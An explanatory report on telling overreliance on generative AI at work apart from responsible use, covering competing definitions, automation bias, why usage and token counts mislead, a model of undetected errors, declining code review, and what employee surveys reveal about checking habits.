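# Overreliance and responsible use of generative AI at work: how to tell them apart

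## What counts as overreliance and what counts as responsible use

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. At work it mostly means chatbots and assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large collections of text and use them to compose answers. People ask them to draft letters, summarise reports, write code or supply a figure. The output is usually usable, but it is sometimes wrong, and then much depends on whether the user notices.

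Reliance means acting on an AI output. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, or that is worse than what the person would have produced alone. Underreliance means rejecting or redoing output that was right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Responsible use also depends on which tasks people give to the tool and whether they follow the rules. Not all researchers define these terms the same way, and an employer who adopts one definition without noticing the others can praise the wrong people.

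### Why wrong answers read well

A language model produces wrong answers by the same process as right ones, so an answer's grammar and tone reveal little about whether it is true. Errors have become rarer but still occur. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. By that stricter standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

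If failures were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The measured figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A worker who asks a chatbot the same question twice may therefore get two wrong answers, so matching answers are weak evidence that the chatbot is right.

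The wrong answers also tend to look plausible. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 7% of their failures, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. These shares are approximate because another AI model labelled the failures. The researchers didn't label the correct answers, so we can't tell from their data whether a hedge signals an error. They also kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. None of these percentages is an error rate for office work. They do show that a model can be right nearly every time and still fail, without warning, on something a person would solve in a minute.

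### Trust, reliance and automation bias

People worried about overreliance on machines long before chatbots, and much of the vocabulary comes from engineers and psychologists who studied aircraft, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguished trust from reliance, which people conflate in everyday speech. Trust is a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose, while reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, yet lack the time to engage it or decide that the effort outweighs the benefit.

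People can also rely on a chatbot they do not trust at all, as a clerk might with forty summaries due by five o'clock. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the advice appropriately. An employer who asks staff how much they trust the company chatbot therefore learns about their attitude, but not necessarily about how well they use it.

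Lee and See judge trust by how well it matches what the machine can do, which they call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also describe specificity, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions of a system. Someone who trusts a chatbot to tidy a paragraph but not to supply a legal citation has more specific trust than someone who thinks of it as simply "good" or "unreliable". Because current models are more reliable at some tasks than others, a single overall level of trust is unlikely to be well calibrated.

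The standard terms for behaviour come from *Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means overreliance, with no implication of bad intent, and it can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. False alarms commonly cause disuse.

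Parasuraman and Riley used a fourth term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. Discussions of chatbots tend to leave this term out, but it is useful because abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Some of what looks like carelessness by staff may therefore result from how a manager introduced the tool.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence for it warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine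 did not flag it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes an experiment that found two forms of overreliance. Participants prescribed drugs using software that raised alerts about dangerous orders. When the software failed to raise an alert, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in a control condition without the software. When it raised false alerts, some participants acted on them. Overall, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%.

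When people use a chatbot, errors of omission are harder to notice than errors of commission, such as pasting in a wrong figure. For example, a manager might ask for the problems in a contract, get a sensible list of four, and never look for a fifth. Checking each item wouldn't reveal the missing problem, because everything on the list is true.

Automation bias is a tendency, while overreliance is a specific instance of accepting a wrong output, and either can occur without the other. For example, a biased user won't accept any wrong answers in a week when the chatbot makes no mistakes. Overreliance can also occur without bias, as when a careful user accepts a wrong figure because the reference work she checked it against had the same mistake.

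Several writers suspect that chatbots make the bias worse. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, argue that people put less effort into thinking of an alternative when a recommendation is fluent and coherent. This sounds right but is still a conjecture. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the idea as plausible and reports that none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

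### Three ways to define overreliance

Most experimenters define overreliance by outcome, as accepting wrong advice from an AI. In an experiment with 342 students, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) measured it as acceptance of an incorrect recommendation from ChatGPT. Raees and Papangelis also use this definition, and they define underreliance as rejecting correct advice. These outcomes are simple to score when a question has a known answer, but much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a draft strategy memo, has none. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers developed these measures mostly on tasks where advice is plainly right or wrong.

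*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines a person as over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem that they would solve more effectively on their own. It criticizes existing measures for counting accepted mistakes, which does not inherently compare how people do with and without the AI. Someone who accepts a slightly flawed translation from a language she cannot read has accepted a mistake, but she is no worse off than if she had worked alone. The comparison also works better for memos, because a memo can be worse than the one its author would have written alone even if no sentence in it is false.

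The drawback is that somebody has to decide what "more effectively" means. Hunter and colleagues accept this, saying that when speed matters as well as accuracy, investigators must judge subjectively how much inaccuracy to tolerate for the time saved.

A definition by process depends on what the person does with the output, so it can be applied without knowing whether the output was right. Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, write that "high-frequency use without verification constitutes overreliance rather than responsible use". Verification means checking an output against something other than itself, such as a source, a calculation or an expert.

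The weak part of the definition is the word "high-frequency". Ren observes that a student may use AI often and still evaluate its advice critically, while brief use can matter a great deal if the student adopts the AI's reasoning without scrutiny. The lack of verification alone seems to make the use overreliance, and frequency mainly determines how many chances there are for something to go wrong.

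### One unchecked figure, three verdicts

Suppose an analyst needs a competitor's sales from last year. She asks a chatbot and pastes the number it gives her, which happens to be right, into her report without checking it.

She did nothing wrong by the outcome standard, because she accepted a correct output. An experimenter who scored each answer separately would count this as appropriate reliance. She probably meets the comparison standard too, since her own search would have produced the same number more slowly. Under the process standard, the lack of a check counts against her, and she is over-reliant if she works like this every day. A single lapse would not meet Costa and colleagues' wording, which describes a pattern of use. The table presents variations of this case.

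| What happened | By outcome | By comparison | By process |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check; the figure is right | Not overreliance | Not overreliance, unless her own work would have been better in some other way | Overreliance, if this is her habit |
| No check; the figure is wrong; alone she would have got it right | Overreliance | Overreliance | Overreliance, if this is her habit |
| No check; the figure is wrong; alone she would have done no better | Overreliance | Not overreliance | Overreliance, if this is her habit |
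| She checked, but the check missed the error; alone she would have got it right | Overreliance | Overreliance | Not overreliance |

She counts as overreliant under all three definitions only in the second case, and even then, whether she meets the process definition depends on her habits. The last case matters to anyone who plans to measure only checking. The purpose of verification is error detection, which means noticing that an output is wrong, but a person can check an output and still miss the error.

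Calling the first case "appropriate reliance" is generous, for reasons Raees and Papangelis explain. A person whose final answer matches correct advice may have judged the advice well, or may simply have had the same answer in mind. If the system is accurate enough, someone who accepts all its advice without judging it will also score well. Half of the experiments in their review measure overreliance by outcome alone or in a similar way. Others use an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which excludes every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start. As a result, researchers use different labels for switching from a wrong initial answer to the AI's right one, including "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

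The choice of denominator matters as much as the label. Suppose the analyst takes a hundred figures from the chatbot in a quarter, three of them wrong, and checks none. A colleague also takes a hundred with three wrong, but checks them all and catches two. As a share of all the figures, the analyst's overreliance is 3% and the colleague's is 1%, so both look careful. As a share of the wrong figures, it is 100% and 33%. Only the second calculation shows that the analyst catches none of the errors, but it rests on three cases. Ordinary work produces too few wrong outputs to judge one person by, which is the main reason some researchers plant errors.

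Each definition therefore requires different evidence. An employer who measures by outcome must know which outputs were wrong. One who measures by comparison needs some idea of what the person would have done alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants recorded this by answering before they saw the AI's advice, but hardly anyone at work leaves such a record. Evidence about process is easier to get, because people can report whether they check and some checks leave traces. It can also expose a bad habit before the habit does any harm. But it cannot show whether the checks catch errors, and someone who wastes hours re-verifying reliable output will look like an ideal user.

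### What responsible use adds

Costa and colleagues, information systems researchers at universities in Lisbon, describe responsible use as a pattern with four components. Appropriate task selection means choosing suitable work for the tool and avoiding prohibited uses. Output verification means checking what the tool produces, for instance by cross-referencing it. Bias awareness, as they define it, means considering that outputs may be biased; it could sensibly also cover the risk that a biased answer sways the user's own judgement. Ethical compliance means following the organisation's guidelines. They treat responsible use as separate from actual use, which they would measure by how often, how widely and how deeply people use the tools.

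Assessing the analyst on each of the four components is more useful than a single verdict of over-reliant or not. Her choice of task was defensible if the firm allows such lookups, but she failed on verification. Bias was barely a factor. Whether she complied depends on whether her employer required her to source her figures. This is a weakness in the framework, because staff can comply fully with thin guidelines and still work carelessly. A high compliance score may therefore reflect the guidelines more than how responsibly staff use AI.

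The components also show that responsible use and overreliance are not opposites. An employee who verifies every line of the output but pastes confidential client data into a tool the company has banned is acting irresponsibly, even though she accepted no errors. Another employee might choose a suitable task, check the answer properly, follow every rule, and still pass on an error that the check missed. Judged by outcome, she over-relied, but it would be odd to call her irresponsible, and disciplining her would mostly teach her colleagues to hide their mistakes.

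The framework is conceptual. Costa and colleagues collected no data, and they say it needs empirical testing. They propose, for example, that employees with more AI literacy (knowledge of how the tools work and where they fail) will use them more responsibly, but they don't estimate the size of this effect or say when it might disappear. Their indicators for each component are illustrations, which others would have to turn into survey questions or observations. They set no threshold for "high-frequency" use and no weights for combining the four components, so two employers could apply the framework to the same workforce and reach different conclusions. The framework works as a list of things to look at, but Costa and colleagues offer no evidence that people who do well on all four components let fewer errors through.

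## Why usage counts do not show whether AI is used safely

Usage frequency, or how often a person uses an AI tool, is far easier for employers to measure than the responsible use that Costa and colleagues describe, because the software records usage automatically. Licences show who could use a tool, logins show who opened it, and prompts show how many requests each person made. Token counts show how much text the model read and wrote. A token is a small piece of text, about three quarters of a word according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026).

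None of these counts shows what a person did with the answer, and the number of prompts does not even show how much output there was to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent (an AI program that carries out a series of steps on its own). In a typical session, each prompt led to roughly 600 words of output for someone who knew little about the task and about 3,200 for an expert. At those rates, if each sent twenty prompts a day, the novice would have 12,000 words to check and the expert 64,000.

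### How staff respond to usage targets

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. Some employees responded by having agents do unnecessary tasks. Several admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking, and one said the cheating happened after managers complained of too little AI use.

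Amazon disputes part of this account. In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, a spokesperson says that employees created the ranking as a beta project without formal approval, and that the company does not treat usage as a performance metric. Both accounts could be true, since an unofficial ranking can still put pressure on people.

The company dropped the leaderboard in May 2026. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that an October memo to its software engineers called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. The memo keeps these measures because its author, Terk Terkowitz, thinks they still correlate well with the results that matter. It advises managers to ask their lightest users why they use AI so little, and to find out whether their heaviest users produce correspondingly more. This is a sensible way to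 use a count, but a manager could follow the advice fully and never learn whether anyone checks the output.

Other companies have gone from rewarding heavy AI use to limiting it. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, names AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart among those that now cap use, mainly because of the cost. Leaderboards and caps both rely on usage counts, so an employer that switches from one to the other learns nothing new about how carefully people work.

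The clearest evidence on targets comes from *When Less Is More* (2026), which studied a firm that set its staff a quota of 200 queries and later lowered it. The researchers read the full text of every query, so they could tell real work from filler. Under the higher target, employees spent time producing queries just to meet it. After the firm lowered the target, measured usage fell, the quality of the queries improved and sales rose. Employees who had clustered near 200 queries changed the most. Among the others, useful queries replaced worthless ones, so total usage hardly changed and the count alone would not have shown the improvement.

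The quota had a benefit, since a mandate can get people to experiment when few would start on their own. But the study measured only sales and the quality of queries, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers staff accepted.

Workers can also use AI less because others will see how much they use it. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers categorized items with the help of AI recommendations, and some knew that a human resources specialist would see how much they relied on the AI. Those workers relied on it 14% less than the control group, whose rate was 30.5%, and gave fewer correct answers, even though the specialist could also see their accuracy. A low usage count can therefore reflect embarrassment and underreliance rather than caution.

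People at companies other than Amazon also seem to use AI for show, although the surveys on this come from companies with something to sell. eWeek's *AI at Work* describes a poll of 1,047 professionals by the recruitment firm Howdy.com, in which 16% admitted to pretending to use AI. Such pretence distorts what people report more than what the logs record. In a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers by the software company GoTo, 60% of the employees felt pressure to use AI and 50% said they relied on it too much (Fortune, 2026). *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a survey of 2,037 American workers commissioned by WalkMe, which sells software to help companies adopt AI. Half said they had spent longer getting AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand, and a log would record that wasted time as use.

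### A model of the errors that slip through

Even when every prompt is genuine, two people with the same count can differ in how much they check and how well they check it. A simple model combines these factors:

errors that slip through = outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked × share of errors caught when checking)

The first two terms give the number of wrong outputs a person receives. The share checked times the share caught gives the fraction of those errors the person catches, and the rest go undetected. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not an estimate for any real tool. The table compares three users.

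| User | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Share checked | Share of errors caught when checking | Errors that slip through | Slipped errors as a share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 90% | 80% | 5.6 | 2.8% |
| B | 200 | 20 | 10% | 50% | 19 | 9.5% |
| C | 40 | 4 | 10% | 50% | 3.8 | 9.5% |

A and B would look identical on a usage dashboard, yet B lets through more than three times as many errors. C lets through the fewest, but only because he uses the tool so little. His habits are as poor as B's, and if his employer pushed him to 200 outputs without changing them, he would also let through 19 errors. A could handle nearly 680 outputs before she let through that many. Using the tool more exposes a person to more errors, but how many they let through also depends on their habits, which a usage count does not measure.

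The quality of the checks matters as much as their number. If B checked every output but caught only half the errors, 10 errors would remain, more than A misses by leaving a tenth of her outputs unchecked.

The model assumes that people check right and wrong outputs equally often, but someone with a good sense of what looks doubtful will check the wrong ones more. If B's few checks covered half of his wrong outputs, 15 errors would get through instead of 19. The model also doesn't account for how the error rate depends on which tasks people choose. Someone with B's habits who used the tool only where it fails 2% of the time would let through 3.8 errors in 200 outputs, the same number as C with a fifth of the use. Finally, the model counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one error each, and it leaves out good output that people reject.

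### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

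This target does not seem to have led developers to produce filler, as token rankings did. If developers had split their work to raise the count, the changes would have become smaller, but the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Output also barely moved when the company announced the target, and rose as individual developers started using AI and kept using it. The target may have led to less filler than token rankings because a change to the company's product is harder to fake than token use.

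Quality also appeared to hold up as output doubled, at least as measured by reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones that caused trouble. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, by the researchers' estimate, but total pull requests rose by more, so the share that were reverts declined slightly across the company.

A revert happens only if somebody notices the problem, though, and people at this company were reviewing a smaller share of pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share reviewed by at least one human other than the author fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. About half were approved without comment both before and after. AI reviewers made up for much of this decline, going from about 19% of pull requests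 to 84%. They may well catch more than a colleague who approves without comment, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them.

Undetected errors can increase while the revert rate stays flat. Suppose that 2 in every 100 changes used to be faulty, and developers found and reverted both. If 6 in 100 are now faulty and developers still find and revert only 2, the revert rate stays the same but 4 faulty changes remain in the product. The study gives no evidence that this happened, but the revert rate alone is not enough to rule it out.

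Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. He and colleagues checked for this and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. They call this test coarse because they could not see which files each change touched. Counting reverts also misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The researchers read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out problems that appear more slowly.

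Review capacity matters because undetected errors can grow faster than output. In the earlier model, if A doubles her outputs to 400 but has no more time for checking, the share she checks falls from 90% to 45%, and undetected errors more than quadruple, from 5.6 to 25.6. A company that sets a volume target without adding hours for checking should expect a similar result, unless the tools become more accurate or automated checks make up for the missing review.

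### Whether practice makes users more careful

Frequent users also have more chances to learn where a tool fails. Someone who works with a chatbot every day may discover that it drops rows from long tables, and start counting the rows or doing that job by hand. In the model, this person faces a lower error rate and catches more of the remaining errors. If most people learned this way, a high usage count would be a rough sign of careful use, and employers would be right to encourage frequent use.

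However, people learn only from the errors they find out about. In the example, A notices about 14 of her 20 wrong outputs, while B notices one. Unless somebody tells B about the other 19, he has seen one failure in 200 outputs and could reasonably conclude that the tool is wrong 0.5% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. He would come to see checking as a waste of time, despite having had as much practice as A, who would have learned where to look for errors.

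He and colleagues found that output kept rising with accumulated use. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached nearly one and a half times the earlier level with the use they had accumulated by April 2026. This is consistent with practice making people more productive, but developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so higher output may partly explain the higher accumulated use. The heaviest users also produced about three times as much as before adoption from the first month through the ninth, while light users gained nothing. A gain that early is hard to attribute to practice. The study did not measure whether developers became better at noticing errors.

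In its analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic examined a different kind of experience, knowledge of the subject. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she knew exactly which reconciliation rules a script had to enforce and caught the case it got wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

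Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice reached "verified success" 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for users with intermediate expertise or more. Verified success meant that Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, month, subject, estimated value and broad kind of occupation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

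Job title mattered much less than knowledge of the subject. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. Most of the benefit of subject knowledge came from moving from novice to intermediate, so a working knowledge seems to help a lot.

The finding fits the idea that people catch errors when they know what a right answer looks like, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Claude based its expertise ratings partly on what users asked it to verify and whether they tended to correct it. Those are checking habits, so the result may partly reflect that people who check get better outcomes, whatever they know. Users may also look more expert when a session goes smoothly. Code that passes its tests can still be wrong, and Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work afterwards.

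The analysis also does not show what effect practice with the tool has. The share of sessions spent on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, but Anthropic released better models in the same months and people began to use the agent for other kinds of work, so the drop is not clear evidence that users learned. An employer deciding whom to trust with a task has more reason to ask how well a person knows the subject than how many prompts they have sent.

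### Who becomes a heavy user

Even with good records, an employer would find it hard to interpret a difference in error rates between heavy and light users, because people choose how much to use AI, and the traits behind that choice also affect their work. For example, a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that people who trust AI more tend to use it more often at work (a correlation of .46). If they also check its work less, heavy users will let through more errors per output even if using AI never changed anyone's habits.

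Skill can bias the comparison in the other direction. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they started using the tools. Anyone who compared adopters with non-adopters would have attributed that existing lead to the AI.

Much of the gap in code review between heavy AI users and other developers can predate the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined review records for 224 organizations' open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, but less than 30% of the changes by people who run many agents at once. In early 2024, before such tools were in use, only about 50% of these same people's changes were reviewed, so roughly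 30 points of the 50-point gap already existed. The further fall may be due to the agents or to other changes in how these people work.

He and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and by using coworkers whose AI use did not change to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their cautious estimate of the gain was 1.46 times, compared with 2.09 times in the raw figures. The rest of the increase, which they could not attribute to individual use, occurred for all developers at once and may or may not have come from AI. An employer could measure the effect more reliably by giving teams access in random order, provided it recorded their errors as well as their output before and after.

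## Asking employees how they check AI output

Usage counts don't show what people do with an answer, but employers can ask them in a survey. Surveys can pick up checks that leave no trace in software, such as phoning a colleague or comparing a figure with last quarter's. They can also cover bias awareness and effort, and they cost little. But people have to remember what they did and be willing to admit it, and small differences in question wording can change the results greatly.

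### How two-thirds can skip a check while half usually make one

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The University of Melbourne researchers ran the study independently, but KPMG, which advises companies on AI, paid for part of it.

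Among employees who use AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it, and 72% had put in less effort because they could rely on it. Yet about half said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always. That figure is an average over five habits, which include checking that output is accurate before using it and considering a tool's limitations. For each habit, 4% to 7% answered "never".

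These results seem to contradict each other because they use different cut-offs. The figure for each lapse counts everyone who had ever committed it, even rarely.

| What employees who use AI had done at work | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% | 66% |
| Put in less effort, knowing they could rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% | 72% |
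| Made mistakes because of AI | 44% | 25% | 31% | 56% |

An employee who checks nine outputs in ten and accepts the tenth unchecked belongs to both the 66% who accept output unchecked, even if only rarely, and the half who usually verify it. If half do usually verify, at least 16% of employees must be in both groups, because the two shares add up to 116%. Excluding employees who answered "rarely" lowers the 66% to 42%, and the groups then need not overlap.

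Melbourne Business School writes that many employees "rely on AI output without evaluating accuracy (66%)". That wording suggests a habit, but the 66% includes people who do this only occasionally. The 42% figure is a better estimate of how many people skip the check with any regularity, though "sometimes" still covers a wide range of frequencies.

The other two results are harder to interpret. Labour-saving tools are meant to reduce effort, so even someone who drafts faster and spends half the saved time checking would report putting in less effort. The 56% who reported making mistakes include only people who found out about them. Someone who never checks may honestly answer "never", so a rise in this figure after a training course could mean that staff had started to notice their errors.

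The figures are also nearly two years old and cover more than chatbots. Of the employees who used AI, 73% used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 45% used voice assistants such as Siri.

### Strain, training and company rules

Employees who felt more strain at work reported more careless use of AI. The correlation was moderate (.31), with strain accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation in careless use. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that pressure to use AI contributes to carelessness, and 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. But strain is not the same as pressure to use AI. Employees also answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether strain leads people to skip checks, mistakes cause strain, or a heavy workload produces both.

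Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to report careless or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but also more likely to say they engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Trained employees used AI more often, which explains part of the gap in careless or inappropriate use, but some of it remained after the researchers accounted for frequency of use. They suggest that trained employees may have formed habits before their employers wrote guidelines, may trust AI more, or may feel their knowledge entitles them to decide for themselves.

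Training could also teach people to recognise carelessness, so that they report more of it. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because the training wasn't assigned at random and accounted for only about 3% of the variation in either measure. The result does show why a questionnaire should cover both good habits and lapses, since training would look harmful if an employer asked only about lapses and effective if they asked only about good habits.

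Questions about rules can also give misleading results. Breaches such as uploading company information to public tools were most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). Part of this gap probably arises because employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist, though it may also be a sign that bans don't work, as Gillespie and colleagues suggest.

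In the statistical model, AI literacy was the strongest predictor of critical engagement, with a coefficient of .41. Higher trust in AI at work predicted less critical engagement (−.24). The survey measured this trust in general, not task by task.

### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week about particular tasks. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants usually described three real tasks each, including the tool they had used and what they had typed into it, which gave the researchers 936 usable examples. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants.

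For each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do it without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the output. They then said whether they had thought critically during the task and explained how or why not. They reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. This share may be high because the researchers first showed them examples of critical thinking, such as verifying a piece of code, so that everyone would understand the term.

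Each extra point of confidence in the AI halved the odds that a person reported critical thinking, which would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. An extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task would instead raise that 60% to about 66%, and an extra point of confidence in evaluating the output would raise it to about 67%. The evidence for these two increases is weaker, and the second only just reached statistical significance.

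This pattern makes sense, because someone who could have written the answer herself can check it against what she knows, while someone who is sure the AI can do the job sees little reason to check. But people may also be confident in the AI because the task is easy for it. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional felt that critical thinking wasn't relevant, which may have been reasonable. Lee and colleagues did not record whether the outputs were right, so we can tell from their results who reported thinking critically, but not who over-relied on AI.

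General trust in generative AI did not predict whether people thought critically once the statistical model included their confidence in the AI for the particular task. Gillespie and colleagues found otherwise, perhaps because they had no task-level ratings to control for. Employers would therefore probably learn more by asking "How confident were you that the AI could do this task?" than "Do you trust AI?"

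Lee and colleagues also asked how much effort various kinds of thinking took compared with working without AI. In 79% of the rated examples, people said that understanding and organising ideas took less effort. They said that evaluating and checking quality took less effort in 55% of examples and more in 16%. The researchers note that "less effort" could mean several things: the AI helped people do the same thinking, people handed the thinking over, they thought less, or they confused the effort of thinking with the effort of the whole task. A single question about effort can't distinguish between these, so it is better to ask separately about producing the work and checking it.

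In their written answers, participants described different ways of checking AI output. Of the 319 participants, 125 said they judged it against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 said they compared it with outside sources such as manuals or websites. Only 23 mentioned looking up the sources the AI had cited.

People also had different reasons for not checking. Fifty-five considered the task trivial, 44 lacked time, and 58 had trouble judging the response, for instance because they didn't know the subject. A sales representative with a daily quota wrote that there was little time to think about the result. Eleven said checking wasn't part of their job, including one who wrote marketing copy that colleagues then verified. A yes-or-no question would make that person look careless, even though the team may have checked the copy well. It also wouldn't distinguish staff who need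 more time from staff who need to know more about the subject.

### Checking only what looks wrong

Tick-box questions suggest answers that people might not have thought of themselves. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* by letting people describe in their own words whether, why and how they check. The researchers, from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. Fewer than half used generative AI for work, so the results describe the public more than employees.

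Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to this question, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said they check rarely or not at all. But open answers are often vague. The 75% includes 28% who said little more than "yes", without saying how often or how they check. Only 13% said "always", and 25% described comparing the output with other sources.

Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. This saves time, but it catches only errors that are noticeable before checking. Many of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* were near misses, which rarely look absurd.

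Suppose a manager receives 100 AI answers, of which 10 are wrong. Four of the wrong answers look odd to her and six look fine. If she checks only the answers that look odd, she will catch at most four errors and miss the six that look fine. If few of the correct answers look odd, she will find errors in most of the answers she checks, so she will think her method works. The less she knows about a subject, the fewer errors will look odd to her.

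Kelley and colleagues warn about this too, and expect that people's inclination to check will change as mistakes become rarer or harder to spot. Some respondents were already less careful. One had checked results at first but became more trusting after using AI for longer. Another wrote that company policy required checking every response, then described using a second tool on responses that seemed suspect. On a tick-box survey, that person might well have counted as someone who always checks.

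### Why good answers can hide poor checks

Employees probably overreport checking AI output and underreport carelessness, especially where a policy requires checks, because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Gillespie and colleagues kept their survey anonymous to encourage honesty and still think respondents may have underreported careless use. An employer's own survey is likely to be more biased, because staff may doubt that it is anonymous and have more to lose if it isn't.

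Words such as "often" and "most of the time" are also vague. Someone who verifies 60 out of 100 outputs and someone who verifies 90 can both choose "most of the time", although the first leaves four times as many unchecked. People also disagree about what counts as verifying. Some take it to mean opening the original document, while others take it to mean only rereading the answer.

Even an honest, precise answer describes only how an employee tries to check AI output, not how well the checks work. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (Fan and Liu, 2026), 91.6% of 313 university students in China agreed that they verify AI output. Only 74.4% said they had become better at evaluating its accuracy, while 89.1% said they had become more efficient. The lower figure for evaluating accuracy does not prove that their checks fail, since a student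 who was already good at this might report no improvement.

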